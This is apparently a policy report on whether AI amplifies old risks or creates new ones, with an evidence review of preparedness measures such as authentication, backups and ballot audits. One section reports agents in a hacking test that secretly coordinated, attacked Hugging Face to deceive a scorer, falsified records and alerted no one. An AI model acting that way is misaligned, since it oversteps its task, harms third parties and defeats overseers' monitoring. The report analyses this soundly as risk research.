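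AI makes the chains more plausible, but research on it has the same gap. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, concludes that AI risks can accumulate and amplify one another, but it leaves out military uses and so most of the link to war. It also assesses 24 countries and finds that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Such reports would let researchers count incidents that stayed contained as well as those that spread.

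## Whether AI mainly amplifies old risks or creates new ones

Stolen passwords, misread signals and captured courts did harm long before AI existed. If AI only makes such harms faster, larger or more frequent, governments can mostly strengthen the defences they already have. If it also causes harm that those defences were not designed to stop, governments will need new ones as well.

### Three tests of novelty

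People who disagree about whether a risk is new often mean different things by "new". Under an actor test, a risk is new if something other than a person or an organisation decides to do the harmful thing. Under a route test, it is new if the harm happens through steps that were not possible before. Hiding instructions for a company's AI tool in an invoice, for example, is a new way to commit an old crime. Under a scale test, a risk is new if a familiar harm has grown so much that existing controls stop working, rather than just work less well.

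A risk that meets none of these tests is an old risk amplified by AI. A risk that meets only the scale test is also, strictly speaking, an amplified old risk, because its causes and actors are familiar, but it may still need new defences.

### The case for amplification

In 2023 the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* judged that AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones by 2025. It expected AI to sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats, and considered it almost certain that some unforeseen threats would emerge. It rated fully automated hacking by 2025 as "unlikely", which on its scale means a 25–35% chance.

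That forecast held up fairly well. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, AI did most of the work, but people still chose the targets and made the main decisions. However, the UK government looked only about 18 months ahead and left out military uses, so its forecast is a poor guide to escalation or to the AI agents of 2026.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader argument for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

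Their argument depends on the gap between what AI can do and what people use it for. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and users have to change their habits, workplaces and sometimes laws. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until they redesigned their buildings and working practices around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

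Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI's risks, like its benefits, arise mainly when people deploy it rather than when developers build it. If so, slow adoption would give regulators time to respond, as they did after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when they introduced curbs on automated trading.

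This account describes hospitals well but is weaker for criminals, who need nobody's approval and can tolerate a tool that usually fails. In autumn 2026, attackers were using a new AI hacking tool within weeks of its release. Harmful uses can therefore spread faster than the careful uses that might protect people from them.

### The case that AI is different

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI belongs with electricity, the car and the internet. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, he agrees that AI's effects on jobs have been slow, but considers its risks fundamentally different because of its emergent capabilities, which appear as models improve although nobody specifically designed them. A larger model may turn out to be good at breaking into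 computers, for example, whereas a larger power station only produces more electricity. Thompson therefore fears that AI could quickly become dangerous in many fields.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), objects that gradual change can still break with the past, because slow adoption reveals something about institutions but not about the technology. Earlier inventions helped people act on their own thinking, while AI can do some of the thinking for them. The essay cites chess as a warning. After a computer beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, he argued for years that a person and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but by about 2013 the person no longer added anything.

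Narayanan and Kapoor answer that chess rewards speed, whereas in many other fields people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. Their critic points to protein structure prediction, where human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy and AI reached about 90%. Gradual change can still produce something unprecedented, as the critic says, but an unprecedented technology can cause familiar harms, so this argument alone does not show that AI's risks are new.

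People who worry about loss of control point to a more specific danger. Developers train agents to complete long tasks, but they can't list every method they would object to. Many tasks are easier with more information, wider access to computers and no interruptions. A capable agent may therefore seek these things without being told to, and hide its actions if that helps it succeed, even if it is neither malicious nor conscious.

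Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not want, the most speculative risk they discuss. They mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until better measurements settled the question. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the danger is more like nuclear war, where further observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty. Observation can still show whether agents act against their instructions outside artificial experiments, as some did in July 2026.

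### The break-in at Hugging Face

That month, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, examined about 1,300 records of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent had to break into an assigned program using a specified flaw, and OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for others in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

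Within hours the agents had found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to check how they had obtained the answers, so they spent days looking for a way to deceive it. On 11 July hundreds of them began attacking Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 took part, and they reached private databases and software. As far as the investigators could tell, the check did not exist, so the agents could have passed by simply submitting their answers.

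Most of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

OpenAI had ordered the agents to hack their assigned programs and had switched off filters that normally limit hacking by one of the two models. Without being told to, the agents communicated, divided up the work and attacked another company. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. To get results that would help the group, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in some settings, which may explain why they were willing to do this.

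The agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified it by writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part, and a third blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them alerted anyone.

### What was old and what was new

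Much of the incident was familiar. The agents used login details that someone had left exposed online, moved from one machine to another and lost their access when the victim cancelled it. OpenAI had also missed the full meaning of a warning. Agents had been using similar message boards since May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage that led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some tests, erased the messages and approved a restart on 7 July, but agents were communicating again the next day.

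The choice of target was new. The Morris worm of 1988 also spread out of control, but it repeated steps that its author had written. OpenAI's agents themselves chose which company to attack and why, and they recruited one another to help, which meets the actor test. The route was also partly new, because older software doesn't attack an outside company for clues when it is given an impossible exam. The incident did not clearly meet the scale test, since cancelling the agents' access ended the attack on Hugging Face.

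Supporters of the "normal technology" view can reasonably say that the remedy is ordinary engineering, such as better isolation and tests that are possible to pass. But the incident is hard to reconcile with their claim that risks arise mainly from deployment. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a rule that covered only products on the market would not have applied to them.

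The incident is also weaker evidence for catastrophe than the number of agents might suggest. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and the investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which excluded a later break-in to its own systems, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days on site and relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read the records. The same model ran 5% of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. These problems leave more doubt about the agents' motives than about the break-in, which Hugging Face also documented.

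### When more becomes different

A familiar harm can overwhelm a control just by becoming more frequent. Suppose a security team works around the clock and can handle 100 incidents a week. Incidents arrive at random, and some take much longer than others. The load is the average number of incidents that arrive each week divided by the number the team can handle.

In the simplest model of such a queue, the chance of having a given number of open cases equals the load times the chance of having one fewer. For example, at a load of 50%, having two open cases is half as likely as having one. Adding up all the possibilities gives the average number of open cases:

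load / (1 − load)

| Incidents per week | Load | Average open cases | Average time until a case is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 1 | 3.4 hours |
| 90 | 90% | 9 | 17 hours |
| 99 | 99% | 99 | 1 week |
| 110 | 110% | No stable average: grows by about 10 a week | Keeps rising |

Going from 90 incidents to 99 is only a 10% increase, but it multiplies the open cases by 11. Beyond 100, the team never catches up. Working a little harder is no longer enough, so the organisation has to add capacity, reduce the number of incidents or decide which ones to ignore. Dealing with urgent cases first helps, but real incidents often come in bursts, which makes the queue longer.

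Whether a surge meets the scale test therefore depends on the defenders' capacity as well as on AI. If the team doubled its capacity to 200 incidents a week, it would have an average of only 1.2 open cases when 110 incidents arrived each week. A large bank might routinely handle a wave of attacks that would overwhelm a hospital.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that AI could cause a catastrophe by amplifying existing risks as well as by creating new ones. In what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, a single overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, ends or permanently cripples human civilisation. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure systems and loss of trust build up and reinforce one another until an event that a healthier society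 would have survived sets off a collapse.

Whether AI amplifies an old risk or creates a new one depends partly on whether society has time to recover between incidents. Suppose each scandal over faked evidence lowers trust in a country's courts by 10 points out of 100, and trust then recovers by 4 points a year. With one scandal every three years, trust recovers fully each time. With one a year, trust falls by 6 points a year, so if it starts at 60 it reaches zero after ten years, even though no single scandal is worse than before.

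Preventing a sudden catastrophe depends on controlling the most capable systems before they can act, while preventing an accumulating one depends more on repairing institutions between shocks and noticing when several are weakening together. But the idea of an accumulating catastrophe is hard to test, because almost any social problem can look like a step towards collapse. The example also leaves out how people adapt, for instance by learning which sources to trust.

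### What 272 experts expected

Without historical data on such outcomes, researchers often ask specialists for estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, before the break-in at Hugging Face. The survey used the Delphi method, with three rounds of anonymous answers, and 214 experts completed all three.

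The survey covered 24 risks, but experts estimated the severity only of those they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations added no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that organisations took practical, cost-effective measures.

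| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures (95% confidence interval) | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition to develop AI | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | At least 5% |

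These figures are averages of personal judgements, and the intervals show only the uncertainty in those averages, not their accuracy. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such specialists tend to give higher probabilities of extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasting. Most participants (79%) came from Europe or North America. The experts may also have interpreted "practical measures" differently.

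The definition of catastrophe also matters. Ten cyberattacks as damaging as NotPetya would cost about $100 billion, which is terrible but very different from a million deaths. The risks also overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

The survey can't settle whether AI's risks are new. Its category of dangerous capabilities includes both people misusing AI and AI acting against its developers' wishes. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask how likely the same harms would be without AI, so their figures do not measure how much risk AI adds. One of the researchers, Peter Slattery, emphasises that AI amplifies existing risks when he discusses cyberattacks, according to MIT Sloan. The survey is most useful as evidence that many specialists think the danger would be serious even if governments and companies took sensible precautions.

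### The tests applied

Most of the harm that AI has demonstrably done so far has come from amplifying old risks. The clearest exception is in cyber conflict, where AI agents have chosen a target without human direction. For escalation and democracy, the evidence that AI creates new risks is still mostly about what could happen.

| Kind of risk | New kind of actor? | New causal route? | Scale beyond existing controls? |
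|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Yes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without an order to do so. | Partly. Hidden instructions can hijack AI tools, but most attacks still use stolen passwords and known flaws. | In some places. Hospitals and schools may patch too slowly to keep up with automated attacks. |
| Escalation | Possibly. An escaped agent could enter a rival's military network, but no known crisis has begun this way. | Partly. Fear of a rival's lead in AI is a new version of an old commitment problem. | Not yet shown. Automated exchanges could move faster than leaders can use a hotline. |
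| Democratic | Not clearly. People still direct the known influence operations and attacks on institutions. | Possibly. Machines could replace officials and soldiers who might refuse unlawful orders. | Possibly. AI-written appeals could overload public offices, but there is little sign that AI content has decided a national election. |

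## Which preparedness measures reduce several risks at once

A government can compare preparedness measures by how many of the three risks each one lowers, how strong the evidence is, what the measure costs and how it affects people's liberty. The number of risks a measure lowers is a poor guide on its own. Suppose cyberattacks, crises between states and democratic erosion are expected to cause 60, 30 and 10 units of harm a year. A measure that lowers all three risks by 10% prevents 10 units of harm, while one that halves only the cyber risk prevents 30. But measures that address several risks are more valuable when shocks happen at the same time, because the same backup power or trained staff can help with all of them.

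### Passwords, patches and unneeded connections

Most ransomware attacks begin with stolen login details, according to industry reports cited in *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025). Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful because logging in also requires something else, such as a code from a phone app. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts on Microsoft's login service over five months in 2022. They estimated that attackers compromised 1.0071% of accounts without this protection and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%. Even when attackers had the password, the second check stopped 98.6% of attacks. It failed 1.66% of the time with text message codes and just under 1% of the time with an app.

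The study was observational, so people who used the second check may have been more careful in other ways. The researchers also worked for Microsoft, which sells the service. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, found a much smaller benefit for whole organisations. Of the eleven controls that the insurance broker Marsh compared, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims.

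Gaps in coverage may explain much of the difference. Consider a company with 100 accounts that face independent risks at Microsoft's rates. Over five months, the chance that attackers take over at least one account is about 64% if the company protects none of them, 10% if it protects all but ten, and 0.8% if it protects them all.

The review found that the measures most strongly linked to fewer incidents were fast patching and "hardening", which includes closing unneeded network connections. In Marsh's data, organisations that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Coalition, an insurer, found that customers with an unrepaired critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim. These are correlations, and companies that take these measures are probably well run in other ways too. But both measures remove routes that attackers are known to use, so a causal effect is plausible.

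Cyber Essentials is a British certificate for organisations that have five basic controls in place. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) examined 45 real incidents and judged that patching would have been effective in 19 of them (42%). The UK government reports that certificate holders are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, though organisations that seek a certificate may already be more careful. Low take-up limits the benefit. According to The Record, just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in 2024, ten years after the scheme began.

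Patching can also cause harm, because a faulty update can shut down thousands of organisations, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. An outage during a crisis may also be mistaken for an attack. Trying an update on a few machines first reduces this danger but leaves the others exposed for longer. AI can help write fixes faster, but staff still have to choose which to install first. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, so it makes sense to start with those in the US government's public catalogue of flaws known to have been exploited.

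These measures mainly reduce cyber risk, but they can also reduce risks to democracy when parties, election offices and journalists use them. For example, two-factor authentication might have kept Russian hackers out of the email account of John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, in 2016.

### Keeping essential services running

Separated networks, offline backups and manual operation limit the damage once an intruder is inside. Researchers know less about separated networks because they can scan a company's public servers from outside but can't see its internal layout. The best evidence comes from cases such as Maersk, where NotPetya spread through an undivided network within minutes. Separation is expensive because engineers have to redesign systems in daily use.

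The evidence on backups is better. Meurs and colleagues studied 481 ransomware attacks on organisations, using records from the Dutch police and a company that helps victims recover. Victims who could fully restore their data were much less likely to pay the ransom. Partial or damaged backups made no clear difference compared with having none. According to the University of Twente's summary of Meurs's doctoral research, organisations with recoverable backups were 27 times less likely to pay.

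An organisation therefore needs to back up its data and practise restoring it. It should not rely on paying the attackers to get its data back. Of the 119 victims in the Dutch study who paid, three never received a key to unlock their data, eight received one that at first worked badly or not at all, and at least nine faced further demands. Backups, however, can't stop criminals from publishing stolen data.

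Manual operation keeps a service going while its computers are down. In March 2019, ransomware struck Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer. The company refused to pay, and workers kept many of its plants running by hand, although the attack cost it about $70 million. In 2015, Ukrainian engineers restored electricity by hand within hours of a cyberattack.

Hospitals are hard to run on paper when their computers fail. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay (2023) studied ransomware attacks on American hospitals using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. Paper forms can replace computerised records for a while, but they don't provide automatic alerts about dangerous drug combinations.

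Backups and manual operation may also lower geopolitical and democratic risks. If water and electricity keep flowing during a disruption, leaders have more time to find out who caused it before they retaliate, and less excuse to claim emergency powers. This is a reasonable inference from past crises, but researchers have not measured the effect.

### Paper ballots and vote audits

A hacker or a software fault could change an electronic vote count without leaving an obvious trace. Paper ballots provide a record that software can't alter later, but someone has to check it. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly chosen ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find it, they count every ballot by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result, so with a 5% limit, a wrong result has at least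 a 95% chance of leading to a full count.

The most efficient version is a ballot-comparison audit, in which officials compare each chosen ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. Suppose the reported winner leads by 2% of all ballots cast. One error can change the margin by at most two votes, by giving the winner a vote that belongs to the loser. If the reported winner actually lost, the machine must have misread at least 1% of the ballots. A random sample of 300 would miss all of these errors only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the 300th power).

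Auditors choose a slightly larger sample so that a minor discrepancy doesn't force them to examine many more ballots. They do this with an inflation factor, commonly 1.039. If no discrepancy appears, the number of ballots they need is:

2 × 1.039 × ln(1 / 0.05) / 0.02 ≈ 311.3

They round this up to 312. This number is almost the same whether voters cast 50,000 ballots or 5 million, but it depends heavily on the margin.

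| Winner's margin | Ballots to check at a 5% risk limit, if no discrepancy appears |
|---|---|
| 10% | 63 |
| 2% | 312 |
| 0.5% | 1,246 |
| 0.1% | 6,226 |

Colorado held the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017. Georgia's audit of the 2020 presidential election was a harder test, because Joe Biden had won the state by less than 0.3 percentage points. Officials counted about 5 million ballots by hand and found several thousand that some counties had missed, but Biden still won. Even after the full count, many of Donald Trump's supporters continued to believe that fraud had decided the election.

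An election audit works only if officials guard the ballots, and it can't show whether the campaign was fair. Romania's 2024 recount confirmed the votes but could not settle the dispute over hidden campaign funding. Audits have little effect on liberty, though officials must ensure that published ballot records don't reveal how individuals voted.

### Warnings, lessons and labels

Other measures are meant to protect people before they vote. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, suggest public awareness campaigns, records of where content came from and tools that detect AI-made media. They do not assess how well these measures work, but other researchers have tested several.

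Advance warnings, or "prebunking", teach people to recognise a manipulation technique before they meet it. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short video advertisements on YouTube that explained techniques such as presenting a false choice between two options. About 22,600 users answered a single question within a day, and those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5 percentage points more often than those who had not. Each view cost about five cents, so even a small effect may be worth paying for. But the trial did not test whether people believed or shared fewer false claims afterwards.

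Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) tested how long such lessons last in five experiments with more than 11,000 people. The effects of texts and videos could last a month, while those of a game faded faster. Reminders helped people remember what they had learned. Warnings can also explain how an institution works. In experiments in the United States and Brazil, John Carey and colleagues (2025) found that explaining election safeguards in advance increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in false claims of fraud. Officials therefore have a reason to explain an audit before the vote as well as afterwards.

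Short lessons in media literacy have mixed results. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) gave Americans Facebook's tips for spotting false news. The share who rated false headlines as accurate fell from 32% to 24%, but the effect had shrunk considerably a few weeks later. The tips also made people slightly more doubtful of true headlines, and similar advice made no clear difference in rural India. Sumitra Badrinathan (2021) tested hour-long lessons in people's homes in the Indian state of Bihar and found no overall improvement.

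Longer teaching worked better in the same state. Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues (2025) tested a four-month course on health misinformation with about 13,500 pupils in 583 villages. Pupils became better at telling true claims from false ones and remained so four months later. The improvement extended to political claims, which the course had not covered, and to the pupils' parents. Such courses cost more than an advertisement, but they are the most promising way to produce a lasting effect.

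Warning labels reach people at the moment they see a claim. Across 21 experiments with about 14,000 Americans, Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that fact-checkers' warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 28% and willingness to share them by 25%. The warnings also worked, though less well, on people who distrusted fact-checkers. However, fact-checkers can review only a fraction of what people post, and Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more believable.

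Labels that identify content as AI-generated are less useful because they don't show whether it is true. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that people trusted headlines less when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if they were accurate or written by a person. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) told about 1,600 Americans who or what had written a policy message. Most believed the label, but an AI label did not make the message less persuasive.

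Deepfake detection is weaker still. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies and found that people identified deepfakes correctly about 56% of the time, little better than guessing. Detection software often does well on the fakes its developers used for testing but badly on new ones. Nuria Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested openly available detectors on fakes that circulated in 2024 and found that a standard measure of accuracy was 45–50% lower than on older tests.

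These measures also differ in how much power they give officials. Teaching people common manipulation tricks lets them judge claims for themselves. A government that labels or removes particular claims could use the same system against its critics, so independent fact-checkers are a safer choice.

### Reports, exercises and time limits

Incident reports help defenders only if victims make them. Meurs and colleagues cite an estimate that Dutch companies report about 40% of ransomware attacks to the police. Aviation offers one way to encourage reporting. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential accounts of safety problems from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it promptly. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar effort for AI, in which companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed an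 EU code that commits them to report serious incidents. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, it was too early to judge the results.

Sharing such reports with a rival could also keep it from mistaking an AI malfunction for an attack, especially if they are shared through a crisis hotline that both sides have rehearsed using. Public reports can help voters hold agencies to account, but they need to leave out personal data and details that would help attackers.

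Joint exercises are useful when they reveal a weakness that someone then fixes. In October 2016 British officials rehearsed for a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and found that the country's plans could not cope with extreme demands. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, the government had completed fewer than half of the exercise's recommendations. In Locked Shields, an annual exercise run from Tallinn, national teams defend simulated networks while answering legal questions and handling the media. This is good practice for a crisis that combines several risks, but it is hard to know how much it would help the teams in a real one.

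Time limits on emergency powers cost almost nothing and protect liberty directly, but they do little if the government's majority can renew the powers indefinitely, as Hungary's did. South Africa's constitution makes repeated renewal harder. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60% of the members. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law when parliament demands it, and the president did so after parliament's vote in December 2024.

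Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that in natural disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive more advantages during an emergency. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments used disasters as a pretext to gain power. The result is a correlation, and a war may require faster decisions than a flood, but it weakens the case for giving leaders unlimited powers out of fear that limits would slow them down when lives are at stake.

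### Finland, Sweden, Taiwan and the European Union

Finland's "comprehensive security" system shares responsibility for essential services among the authorities, companies, voluntary groups and citizens. The state stockpiles fuel, grain and medical supplies, and since 1961 it has run courses where leaders from politics, business and the media learn to handle crises together. Its shelters have room for about 4.8 million of the country's 5.6 million people.

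Shocks have tested parts of this system. In 2020 Finland could draw on stored masks when many countries had none, but its supply agency then bought masks that were unsuitable for hospitals, and the agency's head stepped down. On 25 December 2024 an undersea power cable to Estonia and several data cables failed. Finnish authorities boarded a tanker they suspected of dragging its anchor across the cables, while other connections kept electricity and internet services working. The shelters have not been tested in a modern war. The system also restricts liberty. Finland conscripts men, and in 2024 it passed a temporary law that lets border guards turn away asylum seekers if a hostile state is sending them. Many legal experts said the law violated the country's human-rights obligations.

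Sweden puts more emphasis on advice to the public. In late 2024 it sent the booklet *In case of crisis or war* to more than 5 million households. The booklet explains how to manage for a week without normal services and warns that any message telling Swedes to stop resisting an invasion is false. Its advice to keep some cash reflects a real weakness in payment systems. In July 2021 a ransomware attack on a software supplier disabled the tills of the supermarket chain Coop, which had to close most of its roughly 800 shops. A booklet is cheap and following it is voluntary, but sending one to every home does not show that people have prepared.

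Taiwan has had more practice with several risks at once. When Nancy Pelosi, then US House speaker, visited in August 2022, China held large military exercises around the island. Attackers briefly disabled the president's website, and screens in shops were hacked to show insults aimed at Pelosi. Taiwan's ministries try to answer false claims quickly with short messages that people can share, and independent groups check rumours that people send them. After the presidential election of January 2024, misleading videos seemed to show officials miscounting votes. Fact-checkers could point out that poll workers count paper ballots by hand in public, and the losing candidates conceded on election night. Taiwan's experience suggests that quick corrections work best when people can check the facts, but nobody knows what would have happened without the corrections. Taiwan also punishes some political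 activity on behalf of hostile foreign powers with up to five years in prison, under a law that critics consider too vague.

The EU's Preparedness Union Strategy, published in March 2025, lists 30 actions, including shared stockpiles, regular joint exercises and help for households to manage alone for at least 72 hours. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost electricity. Hospitals switched to generators, but many people could not make calls or pay by card. Engineers restored most of the supply by the next morning. Investigators traced the blackout to a surge in voltage, not a cyberattack. Because the EU strategy had barely begun, the blackout tested national arrangements instead.

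These systems are hard to rank because the places that use them differ in size, wealth, trust in government and the threats they face. Finland's stockpiles and Taiwan's public vote count have at least worked under pressure, which is better evidence than a plan or a successful exercise.

### Measuring how prepared a society is

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a more systematic way to assess a country's readiness for AI risks. They group indicators under three headings:

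- **Vulnerability:** background conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity:** what a country can do immediately after a shock, such as responding to incidents and installing patches.
- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures that reduce the risk, such as training more security specialists.

A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, identified possible improvements, such as larger medical stockpiles and better cybersecurity across government. It could not show whether Australia was prepared enough, because no one had defined an adequate level of preparedness, many sources only ranked countries against one another, and recent data were hard to find.

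The trial covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Democracy appeared only as a background condition, and the framework had no separate category for escalation. A government could fill these gaps by recording how many votes leave a paper record, how quickly officials answer a crisis hotline and how large a majority parliament needs to renew emergency powers. Drill results, such as how many hours a hospital takes to restore its records, would be more informative than a statement that the hospital has a plan.

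Better measurement would also help address the lack of evidence on resilience measures that Bengio and colleagues found. Even the examples they list come from earlier, non-AI harms. Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-made content are not. Funding is also small, with Britain's AI Security Institute offering up to £4 million in grants for protecting society, while private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. Companies have little reason to fund more of this work themselves because most of the benefits go to other people.

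### The measures compared

Offline backups and manual operation have the best combination of breadth, cost and respect for liberty, although the evidence that they lower all three risks is incomplete. Multi-factor authentication and fast patching are the safest investments against cyberattacks, and paper ballots with audits are the strongest protection for a vote count. The ratings in the table are judgements rather than measurements. "Direct" means a measure acts on the risk itself, and "indirect" means it may help by preventing another shock or limiting its effects.

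| Measure | Cyber | Escalation | Democratic erosion | Evidence | Cost | Effect on liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Strong for accounts, weaker for organisations | Low | Minimal |
| Hardening and fast patching | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Consistent correlations | Moderate | Minimal |
| Separated networks | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Mostly case studies | High | Minimal |
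| Offline backups and manual operation | Direct | Indirect | Indirect | Good on ransom payments, otherwise case studies | Moderate | Minimal |
| Paper ballots and audits | Direct, for elections | Little | Direct | Strong mathematics and real use | Low, unless the margin is tiny | Small risk to ballot secrecy |
| Advance warnings and media literacy | Little | Indirect | Direct | Randomised trials, but short lessons fade | Low to moderate | Minimal |
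| Content labels and detection | Little | Indirect | Direct | Good for fact-checks, weak for AI labels and detection | Moderate | Risk of censorship or wrongly discrediting true content |
| Incident reporting | Direct | Direct, if rivals share reports | Indirect | Mostly experience from other fields | Low | Some risk to privacy |
| Joint exercises | Direct | Direct, if rivals take part | Indirect | Weak on real performance | Moderate | Minimal |
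| Crisis hotlines | Indirect | Direct | Little | Historical cases | Low | Minimal |
| Time limits on emergency powers | Little | Little | Direct | Country comparisons and one clear test | Very low | Protects liberty |

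## Restricting powerful AI models or strengthening society against misuse

Backups, audits and trained staff protect people against attackers who already have powerful AI. Governments and AI companies can also try to keep the most dangerous models out of attackers' hands. Most such restrictions only delay access, so their value depends on how long the delay lasts and how well defenders use it.

### What each restriction delays

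| Restriction | Whom it delays | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Most users of one company's model | Rival models, or theft of the model |
| Access for vetted defenders | Everyone the company has not approved | Misuse by someone it has approved |
| Limits on open-weight models | People who want a copy that no one supervises | Releases from other countries |
| Licensing | Companies that need the government's approval | Foreign developers and secret projects |
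| Chip export controls | Foreign developers who need many advanced chips | Use of models that anyone can already download |

Companies often combine staged release with vetted access. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release its Astra model broadly but planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's Project Glasswing likewise gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview. If something goes wrong, the company can close an account or tighten a safeguard.

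Developers can no longer restrict access to a model once they publish its parameters. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) therefore argues that they should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can limit its risks. But one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American ban would mostly restrict American developers and their customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

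The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, about 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The controls explain only part of this gap, because American companies also spend far more. The controls slow the training of new models, but they barely affect a criminal who downloads an existing one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one attempt at a long attack on a simulated network at about $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although on average neither came close to finishing the attack.

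### The argument against "extraordinary" intervention

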